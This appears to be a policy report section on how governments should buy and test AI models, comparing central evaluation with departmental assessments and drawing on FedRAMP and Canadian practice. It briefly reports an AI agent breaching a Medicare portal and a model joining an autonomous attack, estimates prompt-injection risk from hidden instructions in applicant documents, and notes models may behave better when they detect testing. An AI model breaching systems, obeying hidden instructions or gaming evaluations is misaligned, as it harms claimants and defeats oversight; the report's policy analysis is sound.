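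Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, which the Australian government had not purchased, breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that nobody told the government until September. If a department took three months to learn of a fault in its own AI summariser, it could have decided thousands of claims by then. To find and reopen those claims, it would need to know which model version produced each summary, so it would have to be logging inputs, outputs and versions before the fault occurred.

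## Combining tests of the model with assessments of its uses

If 40 departments rent the same model, each has to find out for itself how often the model invents facts, and most have no one who can do this. Under the main design for solving this problem, a central body evaluates each version of a model once and gives its findings to every department. Each department then assesses its own use of the model, relying on the central findings for what it cannot test itself.

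Central tests and departments' assessments can be combined to estimate the risk from instructions hidden in documents from applicants or bidders. Suppose that central tests find that such instructions succeed in 2% of attempts. A benefits office with 100,000 claims a year, where one applicant in 500 hides instructions, would face 200 attempts and about four successes a year. A purchasing office that summarises 500 bids a year, where one bidder in 50 does so, could expect one success every five years, but that success might decide a contract worth millions. These numbers are invented. In practice, only the central body could measure the success rate, and only the departments could estimate the number of attempts and the harm.

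*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar division. Auditors would examine the developer's governance, the model before release, and each application built on it, and findings from one audit would inform the others. The EU's AI Act also separates developers' duties from those that apply to particular uses, though it doesn't give public buyers a central report on each model. Canada came closest to providing such a report with the federal review of GCtranslate, which covered one translation tool. Otherwise, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat leaves assessment to departments, and advises them not to invest in technology unless they have the capacity to understand and maintain it. Few departments could meet that condition for a frontier model without outside help.

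Testing each model once, centrally, could save a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's investigation of Mythos 5 involved six researchers for about three months, or up to 18 person-months. Forty departments doing the same would need up to 60 person-years. A central body that put as much effort into evaluating three new models a year from each of four developers would need up to 18 full-time researchers.

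### What FedRAMP has achieved

The closest working precedent is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the US General Services Administration. It has vetted the security of cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. Traditionally, a vendor documents its security controls, an independent assessor tests them, an agency sponsors the application, and FedRAMP reviews the result. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence, but each still decides whether to allow the service.

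The FedRAMP process was very slow for years. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged in a review of its own record that only just over 350 services had completed it by autumn 2024. Nearly 90 more were waiting. Final authorisation took one to two years, and a newcomer that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two or three. An industry group quoted in the review pointed out that some agencies sponsored no services and relied on other agencies to do so. This is a predictable result of making one agency pay for evidence that all can use, and a good reason to fund model evaluation centrally.

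Nobody can say with confidence whether reuse has saved money overall. GAO found in 2024 that estimates of the cost of an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because agencies and vendors counted costs differently. Nine agencies were using cloud services that had no authorisation. GAO recommended guidance on tracking sponsorship costs, but OMB had not issued any by February 2025, according to GAO's follow-up.

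Model evaluation could not work at FedRAMP's old pace, because the developer might withdraw a model before the findings were ready. FedRAMP was also slow to approve updates, which could take another four to 12 months, according to a software industry group. It now lets vendors make significant changes without advance approval, as long as they notify agencies.

In 2025 FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog. Its reviewers also stopped trying to eliminate every risk and focused on whether agencies had the information to decide for themselves. In the year to September 2025 it completed 131 authorisations under the old process, nearly five times the earlier average of about 27 a year, and cut final reviews to under 30 days. Clearing a backlog inflates one year's total, but agencies also reused existing authorisations 350 times that year, so the basic idea of sharing evidence works.

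A new process, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description of security controls with measured indicators and automated checks. FedRAMP released the full rules in June 2026, and the old route closes in June 2027. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) says that Class B is for light use outside essential work and Class C is for common services that an agency may use throughout its organisation.

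The AI search company Perplexity gained the first full Class C certification in autumn 2026 (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certification in the same class, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. FedRAMP believes that agencies already use the pilot products widely but lacks the data to show it. Its change log (FedRAMP, 2026) records that it also stopped publishing figures on reuse in July, which makes the programme's main benefit harder for outsiders to check.

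### Certified service, untested model

FedRAMP (2025) introduced a fast track for AI products in August 2025. To qualify, a chat service had to offer the account controls that large organisations need, keep customers' data separate, be sought by at least five major agencies or recommended by the government's chief information officers, be available through GSA's main contract catalogue, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. None of these criteria concerns the model's accuracy or behaviour. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the fast-track list.

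A certified service can also receive new models. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that agencies could use GPT-5.5 through its newly authorised service. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August they could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. The attack need not mean that ChatGPT Enterprise was insecure, but an agency about to let the model act through the agency's own software would want to know about it. A security certificate for the service does not show how the model would behave there.

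A central certificate may also lead agencies to neglect their own part of the work. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for cloud services. This shows that central vetting can exist for years without agencies doing all of their own work, though it does not prove that certification made them careless.

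### Central buyers as testers

GSA has gone furthest towards combining purchasing with model testing. It says its USAi platform lets federal staff try several models before their agency buys one. In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre for AI. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, it will help agencies measure performance and security in the work their staff actually do. GSA says the centre will also advise on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and ExecutiveGov reports that it will advise on assessments before launch.

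This arrangement sensibly gives measurement to specialists outside the purchasing body. However, the centre's announced role is to provide methods and support, which is much weaker than the power to keep a model out of government. GSA says the goal is to help agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". A tester may find it hard to publish a result that slows adoption when its partner wants to speed it up.

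Digital Transformation Canada, which Hemmadi (2026) reported would take over running and buying federal technology, has no comparable testing role so far. The Prime Minister of Canada announced that its outside experts would help build the government's ability to evaluate and buy new technology. This could include testing models, but the announcement does not require it.

The government plans to introduce a Digital Transformation Canada Act, as Pringle reported, and Parliament could use it to create a testing duty. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026), a newsletter on public administration, argues that putting digital policy and money in one place makes coordinated government more likely, but warns that reorganisation alone does not guarantee results. This concentration also has a drawback for model testing, because an organisation that must help Canadian AI firms grow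 should not be the only judge of their products. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute could run the tests, but its parent department also promotes industry, so departments would need to see the full results, not just whether a model passed.

### One purchase, from the first idea to renewal

Suppose a Canadian department wants a hosted model to summarise disability benefit files for officers. The table shows how the purchase could go if the government adopted the two-level design. The testing body is hypothetical, and some of the powers go beyond today's rules.

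| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | What can stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the need | Assistant deputy minister | Draft AIA for this use; comparison with simpler software | A simpler tool would do, or no safeguard contains the risk |
| Evaluate candidate models | Testing body | Tests of named versions for invented facts, hidden instructions and performance in English and French | No report on the model, or a report that rules out this kind of use |
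| Hold the tender | Central buyer, with the department | Central reports, bids and minimum scores | No bidder reaches the minimum |
| Sign the contract | Central buyer | Legal review of access, logging and notice terms | The vendor refuses an essential term |
| Test locally and launch | Assistant deputy minister | Error rate on closed files, final AIA and peer review | Errors exceed the limit set in advance |
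| Monitor use and updates | Department for its programme; testing body for the model | Planted errors, complaints, incident reports and repeat tests | The department pauses its use, or the testing body suspends the model everywhere |
| Renew | Assistant deputy minister and central buyer | Record of use, a current central report and rival offers | A poor record or a better rival |

The order of the steps matters because a department may be tempted to sign the contract first. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that cloud vendors do not need an existing FedRAMP certification to win a contract. This lets newer firms compete. A Canadian department could also award a contract before the central report and the local test are complete, provided that the contract makes launch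 and most of the payment depend on them.

A good result in central testing must not guarantee a launch. Suppose the department allows material errors in at most 5% of summaries, but finds them in 9% when it tests the model on 864 closed files. It should refuse to launch. The model may have done better in central testing because the testing body's documents were easier to read than the department's scanned medical letters. The department should send its result to the testing body, which can warn other programmes with similar files.

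Model updates leave a department little time to reassess its use of the model. If a vendor gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing a version and the testing body takes 30 days to evaluate the replacement, the department has 30 days left. Four officers would need about three weeks to compare the two versions on 430 closed files, leaving about nine days to fix problems. The contract should therefore require longer notice or let the department keep the old version until the tests are finished.

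Keeping a second model ready would strengthen the department's position at renewal, but it costs money. GAO found that several larger US agencies use more than one cloud vendor and gain efficiency from it, but also have trouble making the services work together.

The hardest design choice is whether a central testing body's negative findings should bind departments. A body that is held responsible for every failure but not for delays has reason to be too cautious, much as FedRAMP was before its reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk. If its findings are only advice, a department under pressure to launch can ignore them. A reasonable compromise would make the findings binding for uses at level II or above and let departments overrule them for lower-level uses if they publish their reasons. But the score for summarising benefit files is close to the bottom of level II, so someone outside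 the department would have to check the level first.

### The case for simpler alternatives

The simplest alternative is to extend the existing assessments by widening the AIA's trigger and adding questions about invented facts and hidden instructions. This would need no new institution, and it would keep responsibility with the assistant deputy minister whose programme could do the harm. But the added questions would not help a department that has no means of answering them. Forty teams would probably send the same questions to the vendor and copy its replies into their forms. Departments could solve this by attaching test results from a specialist body, but that would amount to the two-level design.

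Others would regulate developers by statute and keep purchasing simple. A statute can cover companies that never sell to government, protect people who deal with banks or landlords, and spare small towns from negotiating with frontier developers. But legislation is slow. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Even a good regulator would also be unlikely to discover that a model misreads one department's French medical letters. Advocates of a statute can reply that departments would still test for such local problems, with better information from developers. Because a purchasing rule doesn't affect other customers' access to a model, a statute is the best way to deal with the model's most dangerous abilities, but it cannot replace an assessment of the use.

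Contract terms work faster than a statute and bind the vendor directly. GSA left its AI clause out of the spring contract update, then issued one around the start of October 2026 as a deviation from the standard purchasing regulation. Contractors had thought a revised draft was better but needed further reforms (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Some who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved to have a final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

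Contract terms help only if the buyer uses them, and Ontario's purchase of AI scribes showed what can happen when a buyer does not insist on the evidence. A central buyer could address this by negotiating once for all public bodies and paying for a permanent team of testers. That team could use the contract to obtain evidence for the two-level design, and the remaining disagreement would then be mostly about who should employ the testers.

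One argument for keeping requirements light is that delays in adopting AI can make people wait longer for help. In the Home Office's trial, AI summaries saved 23 minutes per asylum case. If a benefits programme with 100,000 claims a year could save as much time per claim, each year of delay would mean about 38,000 more hours of staff work, and some clients would wait longer for money they need. Heavy requirements can also lead staff to use tools that nobody has checked. OpenAI argues that public servants should not have to wait for the AI that the rest of the economy uses. It has an obvious interest in this argument, but the history of FedRAMP supports the complaint about delay.

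However, a light rule saves time across the whole programme, while the errors fall on particular people who may never learn why they lost a benefit. The rule is also hard to tighten once staff depend on the product. Its defenders can reply that the government should start with uses that are easy to reverse and add checks as use grows. According to FedRAMP (2026), its new classes similarly let vendors increase their investment and level of assurance as agencies' interest grows. But for decisions about people, the number of users is a poor guide to how much checking a tool needs, because a tool used by six officers can still wrongly refuse thousands of claims.

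The argument for light rules is therefore convincing when a model drafts emails but weak when it summarises benefit files. A two-level design can work for both uses if the central tests are quick and low-risk uses need little more than a short check. If the testing body became as slow as FedRAMP once was, light rules with good local tests would probably serve clients better.

### What the design would leave uncovered

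Evaluating a model for government use does not restrict how others use it. A landlord could still screen tenants with a model that the testing body had ruled out for benefit claims. A fraudster could use the same model as the department to forge medical letters, which the department's copy would then summarise. Published findings might warn some private customers, but they would not be required to read them.

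The design also covers only the public bodies that take part. Provinces and towns could use the central reports if the government shared them, but they would have to run their own local tests. An officer who pastes a file into a free chatbot from a personal account bypasses both levels.

Central testing creates a risk because a mistaken finding would reach every department. If the testing body failed to notice that a model reads handwritten forms poorly, 40 programmes might accept the model for the same wrong reason. Local tests offer some protection, but only if departments run them as independent checks and not as a formality after the central result. Both central and local tests could be misleading if the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves better.

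Finally, the design gives a government no power to make a vendor sell. A developer may decide that a Canadian contract doesn't justify opening its model to testers, or may withdraw when the terms change. The department would then have to choose a less capable model, run an open-weight one, or continue without AI. It can make that choice without pressure only if officers can still read the files themselves.
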